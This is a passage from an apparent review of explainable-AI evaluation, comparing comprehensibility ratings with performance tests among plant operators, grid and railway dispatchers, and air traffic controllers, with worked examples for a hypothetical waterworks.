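Adding explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the interviewees saw three kinds of explanation side by side, some settled on the one they liked and used the others only to confirm it. A chatbot that supplied the appropriate explanation on request did not help much either, because it never explained why their original inference was wrong.

The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen is enough to answer the user's question. If it isn't, the chatbot states the explanation's limit and the reason for it, then shows another explanation that is. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either bars showing each fact's contribution to one score or curves known as individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. For each kind of display, one group had no chatbot, another had a version that only disclosed the limits, and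 a third had the full version.

People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers to questions beyond the explanation | No chatbot | Limits disclosed | Limits and another explanation |
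|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Answers to questions that the explanation could settle also improved, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the bars with the full chatbot. This would not have happened if the chatbot's repeated reminders of what an explanation can't show had only taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. Extra time may account for part of the gain, since participants without a chatbot took 10.1 minutes on average and those with the full version took 16.2. The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that one would not have been enough comes from the nine interviews.

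Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the groups. With the bars, people could recognise the limits more than twice as often and still give much the same rating. Their ratings of whether the bars were detailed enough fell when the chatbot only disclosed limits, and recovered when it also supplied another explanation. Xuan and colleagues think the disclosure made people notice what was missing. An evaluator who used only the detail rating would have rejected the disclosure, even though it improved understanding.

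A control-room display has no room to list every limit, but it could follow the same principle with a line such as "These bars do not show what would clear the alarm" and a link to a display that shows this. Operators on a live shift won't ask ten practice questions first, so the waterworks shouldn't expect gains as large as those in the experiment.

### Ranges instead of single values

Objective tests can also give conflicting results. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 online workers estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. Each participant received either no explanation or one of three types: importance scores, a *point counterfactual* or an *interval counterfactual*. Both counterfactuals describe changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The point version gives a single value for each feature,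 such as living area, and the interval version gives a range.

The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction with any explanation and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than those with no explanation (p < 0.05). The other two groups had no reliable advantage.
2. For 20 more houses, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. No group did reliably better than another at either.
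3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to use the AI's prediction or their own. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues describe the smaller errors in the first part as better understanding of the model. Participants may instead have moved their estimates closer to the AI's prediction, which was on the screen. Predicting the AI's output is a more direct test of understanding, and the interval group did no better at it. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain this, because participants received feedback throughout the second part, including the AI's prediction and its explanation. The explanations seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see, but not anticipate the next one.

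The study only weakly supports choosing intervals over single values, because the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. It also doesn't show that the extra reliance was appropriate. Participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so using it more often was a good policy on average. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the trust was warranted. Their participants did not rate comprehensibility, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed the difference between using the AI well and understanding it.

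### Whether people rely on the right outputs

A waterworks needs to know whether operators make better decisions with an explanation than without one. According to Schuff and colleagues, many studies report that people make better decisions when an AI explains its outputs, but later researchers question how widely those gains apply. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could make people more willing to accept wrong outputs. Bussone and colleagues had already documented the risk of over-reliance in clinical decision support in 2015.

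Schuff and colleagues report that Haag's 2025 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies of explanations in decision support, found no significant difference in task performance between types of explanation. This fits their own finding that format changed ratings but not predictions. It suggests that the waterworks' choice between bars and a sentence may affect how comprehensible alarms seem more than how well operators handle them. The comparison between types does not show how much any of them improves on giving no explanation.

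Not every study finds that explanations make people more compliant. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups received different explanations and one received none. Explanations did not change how often participants followed the advice. Perceived explainability correlated with trust (p < 0.0001) and with performance (p = 0.01), though Schuff and colleagues describe the correlation with performance as only modest. Participants already knew their scores when they rated explainability, so their performance may have influenced their ratings.

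An explanation can improve reliance without changing the overall rate of compliance, if it leads people to accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. The evaluator therefore has to measure acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately.

The alarm study already collects the necessary data, since operators say both before and after seeing each alarm whether they would send a fitter. The informative cases are those in which an operator first decided not to send one, because the alarm contradicts her only then. Suppose the 96 pairs of decisions include 40 such cases.

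| The alarm was | First decided against a fitter | Then changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Wrong | 16 | 10 (63%) |

The operators made 18 changes for the better and 10 for the worse, so the alarms improved their decisions overall. But they changed their decisions almost as often after a wrong alarm as after a correct one. Joint performance alone would hide this problem, and an engineer should ask why the display does so little to help operators resist false alarms. If a new explanation raised both rates of change equally, operators would follow the monitor more often, but their reliance on it would be no more appropriate.

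### Reading 96 pairs of ratings and predictions

Suppose the evaluator adds a forward-simulation question about another pump after each rating, and the model raises an alarm in half the cases. In the invented results below, ratings from 5 to 7 count as high.

| Rating | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5 to 7) | 39 | 21 | 60 | 35% |
| Low (1 to 4) | 18 | 18 | 36 | 50% |
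| All | 57 | 39 | 96 | 41% |

After low ratings, the operators were wrong half the time, which is what guessing would produce. After high ratings they did better, so the ratings seem to carry some information. But 65% right is less impressive than it looks. If operators knew the answer in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65

and k is 0.30. By this rough calculation, a high rating came with real knowledge of what the model would do in only three cases out of ten.

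In the table, 21 of the 39 wrong predictions followed a high rating. If the engineers checked only the low ratings for misunderstandings, they would miss 54% of them.

The 15-point difference between high and low ratings is also uncertain. Treating the 96 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval from about −5 to 35 points, and the true uncertainty may be larger because the same eight operators answered repeatedly. The ratings could therefore be moderately useful or of no use. The engineers should also compare high and low ratings within each operator. Two experienced operators who rate everything high and predict well could produce the whole difference, even though their ratings don't distinguish one alarm from another.

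The 21 cases with a high rating and a wrong prediction deserve attention first, because neither the operator nor her rating signals a problem. The engineers can look up the faithfulness check for each of those alarms. If the explanation named the wrong reading, they should correct the explanation. If it was faithful, the operator may have over-generalised it, and a note about its limits may help. The 18 cases with a low rating and a right prediction point to a different problem, such as a display that operators find hard to decode.

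One prediction per alarm is a coarse test because an operator can fully understand the alarm for pump 4 and still predict wrongly for pump 7. It would be fairer to check a rating of one decision by asking how that decision would change if pump 4's inputs were different. The evaluator could alternate the two kinds of question, as long as the rating always comes first, since a hard question might otherwise lower it.

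### Why keep a rating that diverges from performance

Ratings are a poor guide to understanding, but by Schuff and colleagues' argument, the waterworks should still collect them alongside its tests. Their example comes from teaching. In a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, students learned more in classes where they worked actively than in lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. A test alone would have shown that active teaching worked, but not that students might lose motivation because they believed otherwise.

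Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that interfaces designed to reduce over-reliance involved a trade-off between people's ratings of the system and their performance with it. Operators at a waterworks could react in the same way to a display that makes them think. If the waterworks chose displays by rating, it would tend to reject such designs, but if it ignored ratings, it might install them and then find that operators had stopped opening the explanations.

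Research on ordinary software supports keeping both measures. A meta-analysis by Nielsen and Levy found that users' preferences and performance usually agree but can lead to opposite conclusions. In one study that Schuff and colleagues cite, people preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative. They valued something other than speed. An operator who prefers a sentence to bars may also have a good reason that a prediction test doesn't measure.

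A mismatch between ratings and test scores can guide what to do next. If a display gets low ratings but good scores, the waterworks can keep it and show operators their results, so they learn that the effort is helping. If a display gets high ratings but poor scores, further praise from operators doesn't justify leaving it unchanged.

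## Ratings by operators of plants, power grids and railways

Researchers have tried out AI explanations with operators in copper mining, pulp production, a power plant and a factory, and one AI tool is in use in a power grid's control room. Operators' working conditions affect both how they rate an explanation and how an evaluator can collect the ratings.

Operators face time pressure in short bursts. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes the control room of a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg in Germany, where four or five people work shifts of 8 to 12 hours. On a good shift almost nothing happens, but when something goes wrong, an operator may have to compare dozens or even hundreds of signals. Ratings collected during quiet hours are therefore weak evidence of whether operators can follow an explanation under time pressure.

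Operators also form their own explanations. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) observed in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when a process drifts, operators plot several sensors together and look for a pattern they recognize from experience as a cause. An operator may therefore rate an explanation low because it is unclear, or because she understands it and thinks it is wrong.

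*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes operators of power grids, railways and airspace who choose among a very large number of possible actions, under tight time limits and with conflicting goals. Their decisions depend on each other, so an operator may not see why an AI system recommends opening one switch until she sees the two actions that should follow.

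Few people can give such ratings, and their employers can't spare them for long. The three studies of working operators described below had 14, 5 and 3 participants.

### Fourteen operators in mining and pulp production

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting dashboard with eight control-room operators from copper mining and six from pulp production. The mining model forecast the outcome of flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore. The pulp model forecast Kappa, a measure of pulp quality. Both models were transformers, a type of neural network, and assigned each sensor a weight indicating its influence on the forecast.

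The dashboard showed the forecast as a curve and indicated how precise earlier forecasts had been. A matrix displayed the weights, and operators could call up the readings of any sensor. None of the operators had seen the dashboard before. The sessions took place in a room away from the running process for safety reasons.

Each session combined three methods. First, the operator explored the dashboard one part at a time, said aloud what she thought it showed, and then compared the explanations. She then did a forward simulation task, in which a facilitator covered a new forecast with paper and she pointed to where she thought the curve would go and said how many units it would rise or fall. The facilitators also asked about satisfaction throughout the session and gave her a questionnaire with a five-point scale at the end.

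In the prediction task, only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations to predict the hidden forecast. The others looked at the sensors they consult every day and predicted the process itself, because the task resembled their normal work. Brorsson and colleagues list six pulp and eight mining operators as participants, which doesn't match these group sizes. The exact proportion is therefore uncertain, but most operators ignored the explanations.

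An evaluator could easily mistake this for understanding. Suppose the model correctly forecasts whether Kappa will rise or fall in 80% of cases, and an operator who ignores the explanations is right about the process in 75%. If their errors are unrelated, her predictions match the model's in

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

or 65% of cases, although she knows nothing about the model. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and wrong ones. With half of them wrong, the same operator would match the model only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

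All eight flotation operators had trouble finding the information they needed for their predictions. The facilitators had to ask several follow-up questions to learn that this was because the dashboard lacked sensors the operators normally check. A low rating would have indicated a problem without identifying the missing sensors as the cause.

Brorsson and colleagues don't report the questionnaire scores or how accurate the predictions were. Their results therefore can't show whether operators who found the dashboard clear also predicted the model better, or whether the four who used the explanations benefited from them.

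#### How the operators misread the dashboard

Zhang and colleagues analysed the interviews with the same 14 operators. Most did not understand the importance matrix at first glance, and many misread other parts of the dashboard.

| On the dashboard | What it meant | How some operators read it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor with high importance | The forecast relied heavily on this sensor | The sensor would cause the forecast change |
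| Kappa as an important input for forecasting Kappa | Earlier values help to predict later ones | A puzzle, since Kappa does not cause itself |
| Ranges showing the accuracy of past forecasts | How far to trust the current forecast | Limits within which the process should stay |
| The day of the month as an input | The model had found the date useful | An input with no place in the process |

Most participants also believed that the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results. A few thought it could intervene in the process, for example by changing chemical doses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already work with, some of which calculate and set doses.

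The causal misreading is probably the most dangerous for anyone who relies on ratings. An operator who thinks the most important sensor is the cause has a simple, familiar explanation, so she could honestly rate the matrix 6 out of 7. She might then adjust the wrong part of the process. The facilitators found the misreading because they let operators describe the screen before anyone explained it. If they had started with a demonstration, as many evaluators do, they might have missed it.

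Some operators understood the matrix but disagreed with the model's priorities. A separate agreement item, like the one suggested for the waterworks, would let them record that disagreement.

### Other evaluations in the EXPLAIN project

The 14-operator study was part of EXPLAIN, a publicly funded project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners and eight industrial applications. Dix and colleagues worked in the same project and asked operators for numerical ratings.

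A dashboard built for the Boxberg power plant detects unusual conditions with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. The developers trained it on data from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The size of each signal's error indicates how much that signal contributes to the anomaly. A ring-shaped chart displays each signal's share of the total error. If three signals have errors of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

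The dashboard also showed similar past events, related alarms, and a comparison of each signal's actual course with the course the network predicted. Operators could confirm or reject an anomaly and add a note.

In September 2023, the team presented the dashboard to a group of operators at the company's training centre, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. They rated how helpful each part of the dashboard was, from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave the ring chart the highest rating, because it would show them where to send a colleague to look for the fault. Most also rated the comparison of actual and expected readings "absolutely helpful", because making this comparison on their current screens takes many manual steps.

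These ratings measured helpfulness, which only partly overlaps with comprehensibility. An operator can find a chart helpful because it points to the right mill, even if she does not know how the software calculated the percentages. She may also understand a list of alarms perfectly but have no use for it.

Operators in one power plant preferred the ring chart to every other explanation, while most operators in the mining and pulp study struggled with the importance matrix. Both displays show how much each signal counts. Perhaps the ring chart is better, since it has fewer numbers and answers a question that operators ask anyway. It also suits power-plant work, where someone has to go out and inspect a particular machine. The method may be another reason for the difference. Dix and colleagues explained the dashboard before asking for ratings, so an operator who had misread the chart could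 still have given it a 4.

Nobody at Boxberg had to diagnose an anomaly with the dashboard, which ran on exported data instead of the live plant. The interviewers had also built the tool, so the interviewees may have been polite about it. Their comments still led to improvements. They pointed out that a young field operator might not be able to read the coded sensor names, as experienced operators can, so the team added a component that decodes them. The team also added a short summary in plain language. Five people were enough to find these problems, but far too few to estimate how a typical operator would rate the dashboard.

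The developers wanted to retrain the model on the operators' verdicts, but the interviewees warned that some colleagues might reject every anomaly, after which the system could stop showing real ones. The same risk would arise if the waterworks used comprehensibility ratings to decide which alarms to hide, because an alarm that operators don't understand may still be correct.

#### The project's advice on questionnaires

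The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on these and other applications, recommends combining surveys, interviews and observation, and using surveys when there are enough participants. It warns that operators tend to talk about the process, so facilitators have to bring them back to the AI's output. It also notes that operators, unlike designers, often don't separate a model from its explanation. If they don't, an operator may rate a clear explanation low because the forecast beside it was wrong.

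The guidebook recommends the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues as a questionnaire, but only the first of the nine statements it prints under that name has the published wording. The list leaves out the published statements about how to use the tool, how accurate it is and when to trust it, and adds new ones such as "The explanation was easy to understand".

The guidebook's version may suit single alarms better, since one of its statements is about whether the explanation helped the user understand why the tool did what it did. But a plant that uses this version can't compare its scores with those from studies that used the published statements.

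The guidebook describes further evaluations without giving scores. Operators using a later flotation dashboard differed in how well they understood a band that showed the forecast's uncertainty. Past examples could help them, but sometimes confused them because the dashboard drew the old curves over the current ones. In electronics manufacturing, users who check circuit boards liked to see a heatmap of the suspected defect together with a picture of a good component. With the picture, they could compare the board directly without working out what the colours meant.

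### Press operators and aerospace workers

A factory experiment came closer to the comparison needed at the waterworks, between decisions with and without explanations. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had three experienced operators of an automotive press line respond to four simulated faults. Each operator handled the faults once with plain warnings and error codes, and once with a display that added causes, a confidence indication and a recommended action.

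Apak measured response time, the accuracy of decisions, workload and trust, but did not ask operators how comprehensible each warning was. Apak reports that with the explanations, trust was more balanced and operators were more aware of the situation, but the paper contains no figures for any of the measures. Apak also does not report which display operators saw first, which matters because they could have remembered a fault when they met it a second time. The display with explanations included instructions on what to do as well as the reason for the warning, so even a large improvement would not have shown that the explanation was responsible.

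In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing* (2025), Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues asked 15 professionals to sort 15 features of AI systems by whether they help explainability, hinder it or make no difference. Participants favoured feedback on their input and error messages with guidance, and they consistently saw technical jargon as a hindrance. They gave the highest priority to the transparency of the algorithms. Such a list is useful to designers before they build a display, but people who say they want transparent algorithms might still find one incomprehensible when they see it.

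### Herm's survey on turbofan maintenance

The plant studies leave open whether people who rate an explanation highly also understand more. Herm, Wanner and colleagues addressed this question in *I Don't Get It, but It Seems Valid!* (2021), in which they asked 165 people about perceived explainability and then tested them. Each participant worked through one of three scenarios with different stakes: wine quality, bakery sales or the maintenance of turbofan engines.

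The participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were not operators. One participant in the turbofan group commented that they had read about the subject for the first time that day.

The questionnaire, *AI for Decision Support System*, presented six models that made the same kind of prediction, which in the turbofan version was an engine's remaining useful life. The models were a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees combined), a linear regression, a support vector machine, a neural network without any explanation, and a neural network with an added explanation. Participants rated their agreement with "The presented explanations are good" for each model on a seven-point scale.

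The instructions asked participants to consider both the algorithm's logic and its result, which makes the item double-barrelled. Someone who found the result convincing but the logic obscure had to combine both judgments in one rating. The word "good" is also broader than "comprehensible", so a participant could reasonably rate a thorough but difficult explanation as good.

Participants then chose the model they would want as a support system and imagined that a supervisor had asked them to explain its decision. They answered six questions about that model:

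- Two retention questions checked what they had read, for example whether sensor 5 influences the engine's remaining life.
- Two transfer questions asked them to apply it. One was about how sensor 12 affected this engine compared with others, and the other was about what to examine when buying a used aircraft.
- Two recall questions had them fill in missing words in a sentence about the explanations, without looking back.

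The test has weaknesses. One retention question asks whether sensor 14 has a positive or a negative influence, but the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "no information provided". Participants could also fill in the missing words from general knowledge of what such explanations contain. No question required participants to predict the model's output for a new engine.

According to the paper's abstract, adding an explanation to the neural network led to high comprehensibility and good problem-solving compared with the other models. However, each person answered questions only about the model they had chosen. People who preferred the explained network may have differed from those who preferred a decision tree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation.

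#### How closely ratings and test scores agree

Herm and colleagues published the participants' answers with the paper, so one can correlate each participant's rating of the chosen model with the share of the six test questions they answered correctly. The correlations for the wine and bakery scenarios are very different.

| Scenario | Everyone | Without those who chose the unexplained network |
|---|---|---|
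| Wine quality | 0.47 (55 people) | 0.26 (47 people) |
| Bakery sales | −0.07 (53 people) | 0.05 (46 people) |

The right-hand column leaves out 15 people who chose the neural network that came without an explanation. One of them said the other models' explanations were too complex. In the wine scenario, those who chose this network mostly rated it low and averaged 2.3 correct answers out of six, which strengthened the correlation. In the bakery scenario, their average rating was also low, but they averaged 5.0 correct answers, more than the other participants. They may have found the questions easier, because "no information provided" is often the right answer about a model that comes without an explanation.

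Among people who chose a model with some explanation, the link between rating and test score is therefore weak at best. A correlation of 0.26 would account for about 7% of the differences in scores (0.26² = 0.07), and with so few people neither 0.26 nor 0.05 differs reliably from zero. Participants had picked their own model, and most had rated it 5 or higher. Such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation, so the link might have been stronger if the researchers had assigned models at random.

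Neither figure transfers directly to engine maintenance, let alone to engine mechanics. An experienced mechanic's knowledge could improve the test score, the rating or both. The same rating item and the same kind of test gave a moderate correlation for wine and none for buns, so it would be unwise to assume a fixed relationship between ratings and test scores.

### A tool for grid congestion

When too much power flows through a line, a grid operator can sometimes relieve it by changing how the lines are connected. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that recommends such changes to operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Suitable changes are hard to find because just 20 switches with two positions each allow 2²⁰ arrangements, or more than a million. The tool searches for them a day ahead or during the same day.

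GridOptions gives the operator several options, with evidence for and against each. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both overreliance and underreliance, because she does more than accept or reject a single recommendation.

In 2025, Viebahn and colleagues published a user-experience evaluation of GridOptions, which they call one of the first AI-based support tools in the control room of a transmission grid. A user-experience score reflects how people find working with the tool as a whole, so it could be high because the map loads quickly or low because the operator has to log in twice. An evaluator would need a further question to learn whether operators could follow the evidence for a particular option.

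That question needs more careful wording than the one about the bearing alarm. If the tool offers three options and the operator picks the second, "How comprehensible was this decision?" could refer to why the option relieves the line, why it was among the three, or why it is better than the first. An evaluator could instead ask "How well do you understand the reasons for and against this option?" about each option. The answers would also show whether operators chose an option merely because it was the only one they understood.

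The test of reliance would also have to change. When a system gives a single recommendation, an evaluator can count how often operators accept right and wrong advice. If it gave several options, she could run each one in a simulator and see how often operators picked one that reduced the load on the line without causing problems elsewhere.

Ratings are easier to collect in day-ahead planning than in an alarm room, because an operator planning for tomorrow can usually spare a few seconds for a question. She also rates the option before anyone knows how it will turn out. But a day-ahead rating can't establish whether she would understand the same display during a disturbance.

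### AI4REALNET: grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for operating power grids, railways and air traffic. It simulates power grids with Grid2Op, trains with Flatland and aircraft with BlueSky. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's public report for October 2024 to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* (deliverable D4.1) organises the work into two validation campaigns.

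The framework covers technical and human performance. Programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures disturb the simulated network, and the evaluators measure how well the AI recovers. People complete protocols for workload, trust and user experience on a platform called InteractiveAI. AI4REALNET's earlier *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* also combines quantitative and qualitative indicators of how people and technology work together.

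The public report lists explainability among the project's indicators but gives no definition, question, scoring method or comprehensibility rating for it, so it is unclear whether users have to judge anything. A developer could calculate the indicator from the model, for instance by counting the branches of a decision tree. A tree with five branches would then score better than one with fifty, even if operators found the five branches meaningless.

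CORDIS also credits one of the project's AI agents with "ensuring explainability and safety" after it outperformed other agents. The report describes no user tests to support the explainability claim. Until operators have worked with the agent, the claim is better read as a description of how the developers built it.

The project's simulators would suit a rating study like the one at the waterworks, with the simulated attacks and failures supplying the surprising cases.

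Railways need such a study most. When trains run late, dispatchers have to reorder or reroute them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe software that supports this work in Switzerland and Germany, and growing research into AI that learns to reroute trains in the Flatland simulator. According to the public report, the project demonstrated its framework for railways, but the report includes no ratings from dispatchers.

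A dispatcher's comprehensibility rating for an AI recommendation can depend on how much of the overall plan she has seen. Suppose the system recommends holding a regional train at a junction for four minutes. This looks like an added delay until she sees that an express and a freight train will pass during the wait and that the regional train will still make its connection. She could rate the recommendation 2 before seeing the rest of the plan and 6 afterwards. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether the question is about the single move or the whole plan, and show the dispatcher the same amount of the plan each time.

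Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that decisions in railways and air traffic are more similar to each other than to decisions in power grids. Until railway dispatchers have rated AI decisions themselves, results from air traffic controllers are probably a better guide to the dispatchers' reactions than results from plant operators.

### Which studies rated single decisions

The studies with published details differ in what people judged and in whether the researchers also tested their performance.

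| Study | Who took part | What they judged | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brorsson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | 14 control-room operators | A forecasting dashboard and its parts | Predicting a hidden forecast, with no accuracy reported |
| Dix and colleagues | 5 power-plant operators | The helpfulness of each dashboard part, from 0 to 4 | None |
| Apak | 3 press-line operators | Trust and workload with two displays | Response time and accuracy, with no figures reported |
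| Morandini and colleagues | 15 aerospace professionals | Features of AI systems in general | None |
| Herm and colleagues | 165 online participants | The explanations of six models, from 1 to 7 | Six questions about the chosen model |

The operators in the table judged dashboards, displays or features, and none rated the comprehensibility of AI decisions one by one. A developer can use their answers to choose what to put on a screen, but not to identify which alarms or forecasts need a better explanation. Published ratings and test scores for the same people are available only from Herm's survey, whose participants had no experience of the job.

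Having few operators doesn't justify leaving out ratings of individual decisions, because each operator can rate many, as with the eight at the waterworks. If the 14 operators in mining and pulp production had each rated six forecasts, the researchers would have had 84 ratings. They had already prepared the harder part, a forecast hidden under a sheet of paper. An evaluator could show an operator one forecast with its explanation, ask how well the operator understands why the system made it, then cover the next forecast and ask the operator to predict it.

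She should also keep the interviews. If an operator had given a rating of 6 and then said "this sensor is causing the drop", the comment would have exposed the misreading of the importance matrix, which the rating or a lucky prediction could not have done. Asking "What does this part of the display tell you?" after two or three of the six forecasts would take a few minutes per operator.

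## Ratings by air traffic controllers and supervisors of unmanned vehicles

Air traffic controllers, unlike the plant operators, have rated AI decisions one at a time, in simulators for two European research projects, ARTIMATION and MAHALO.

A controller's main duty is to keep aircraft from colliding. En-route controllers, who handle high-altitude traffic between airports, look several minutes ahead for a *conflict*, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close. When they find one, they tell one or both pilots to change heading, altitude or speed. An individual AI decision in this job is either an alert that a conflict is coming or an *advisory*, which proposes a way to resolve it, such as turning one aircraft slightly to the right.

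Time matters because a turn works less well the later it starts. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude approach each other on parallel tracks 4 nautical miles apart. Each covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, and they will pass in five minutes. If one of them turns 5 degrees away from the other with t minutes left, they will pass at a distance of about

4 + 7.5 × sin(5°) × t

nautical miles. An immediate turn gives 7.3 miles, but the same turn three minutes later gives only 5.3. Each minute the controller spends reading an explanation costs about 0.65 miles of separation.

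### Heatmaps of safe and unsafe routes

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested whether explanations help controllers who receive AI advisories. The participants, at a training school in Toulouse, were 11 experts with an average of 15 years' experience and 10 students about to start work at a control centre.

A genetic algorithm produced the advisories. It creates many sets of possible routes and scores each set on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best-scoring sets, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process.

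The "black box" display showed only the proposed routes, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap display added the routes that the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked changes that kept the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that did not. The end of a green area also showed a controller how long she could wait before ordering a turn.

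The heatmap came from the algorithm's own search, so it is probably faithful about which routes are safe. But it doesn't show how the algorithm weighed route length against the number of orders, so it can explain why the algorithm rejected a red route but not why it preferred one green route to another.

Participants answered questionnaires with five-point scales and wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). The researchers calculated workload as

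workload = frontal theta activity / parietal alpha activity

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. As a task becomes more demanding, frontal theta tends to rise and parietal alpha tends to fall, so a higher ratio of theta to alpha indicates more effort. The researchers also subtracted alpha activity on the left of the forehead from alpha activity on the right, and used the difference as a sign of how readily a person accepts something.

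| Measure | Heatmap compared with black box | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (EEG) | Lower (p = 0.034) | No reliable difference (p = 0.454) |
| Acceptance (EEG) | No reliable difference (p = 0.070) | No reliable difference (p = 0.094) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected benefit to own work | No reliable difference (p = 0.620) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

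The heatmap's effects did not differ reliably between experts and students. Its effect on workload was small compared with the differences between people, accounting for only 1.6% of the variation in workload. Workload may have fallen because the heatmap made the advisory easier to judge, or because participants thought less about whether it was right. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

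### The comprehensibility ratings

According to the appendix of the article by Cartocci and colleagues, participants completed a three-item questionnaire on how comprehensible the proposed solution was, whether they agreed with it and how confident they were in it. The article reports no results for these items.

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, describes 21 participants with the same ages and jobs, so the two papers almost certainly report on the same people. It includes a third display, a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest moment at which the controller could still act.

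Each trial began with a 45-second video of the traffic. Participants then studied the advisory for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would give and rated two statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement and type of conflict | Black box | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand", easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The same, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
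| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| The same, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The heatmap was meant to show the reasons for solutions, but it made them seem harder to understand and did not improve the "why" rating. Harder conflicts lowered that rating by almost a point. Perhaps controllers who saw only the black box worked out the reason from the traffic, as the waterworks operator could from a whining pump.

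These averages call for caution because they are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests they come from nine people instead of 21. Hurter and colleagues also report separate averages for understanding how the system generated its advice. Experts gave the black box 4.0 and the heatmap 3.5, while students gave them 4.4 and 4.1. The heatmap did not raise the average in any of these comparisons.

Hurter and colleagues merged the answers to the two statements for their statistical tests because they were correlated. The black box scored reliably higher than the storyboard (p = 0.030) but not than the heatmap. The heatmap changed how easy a solution seemed without changing whether people felt they knew the reason for it, and merging hid this pattern, the most useful one in the table.

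#### Two papers with opposite results

The papers contradict each other on whether participants preferred the heatmap to the black box. Both combine ratings of whether participants wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its display. Cartocci and colleagues report higher combined scores for the heatmap (p = 0.048), whereas Hurter and colleagues report higher scores for the black box (p = 0.033).

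The interviews support Hurter and colleagues. All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. The experts said it was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Some participants worried that the heatmap would hide important information on the radar. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the evidence that heatmaps make controllers more willing to use AI remains weak.

Experts also objected to the advice itself, and a clearer picture of the algorithm's solution would not have removed that objection. They sometimes spread small changes over several flights so that no single flight has a long detour, but the algorithm tended to reroute fewer aircraft.

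### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

The MAHALO project asked whether automation should match the way a controller works, be transparent, or both. Its researchers use *conformance* to mean how closely the advice matches the controller's own solution, and *transparency* to mean how much the system reveals about the reasons for its advice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* nicknames the four combinations of conformance and transparency.

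| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid AI": strange advice for no apparent reason | "Peculiar AI": strange advice for a clear reason |
| **High conformance** | "Confusing AI": the right advice for no apparent reason | "Perfect AI": the right advice for a clear reason |

A comprehensibility rating ought to distinguish the columns of this table. If it follows the rows instead, it measures agreement.

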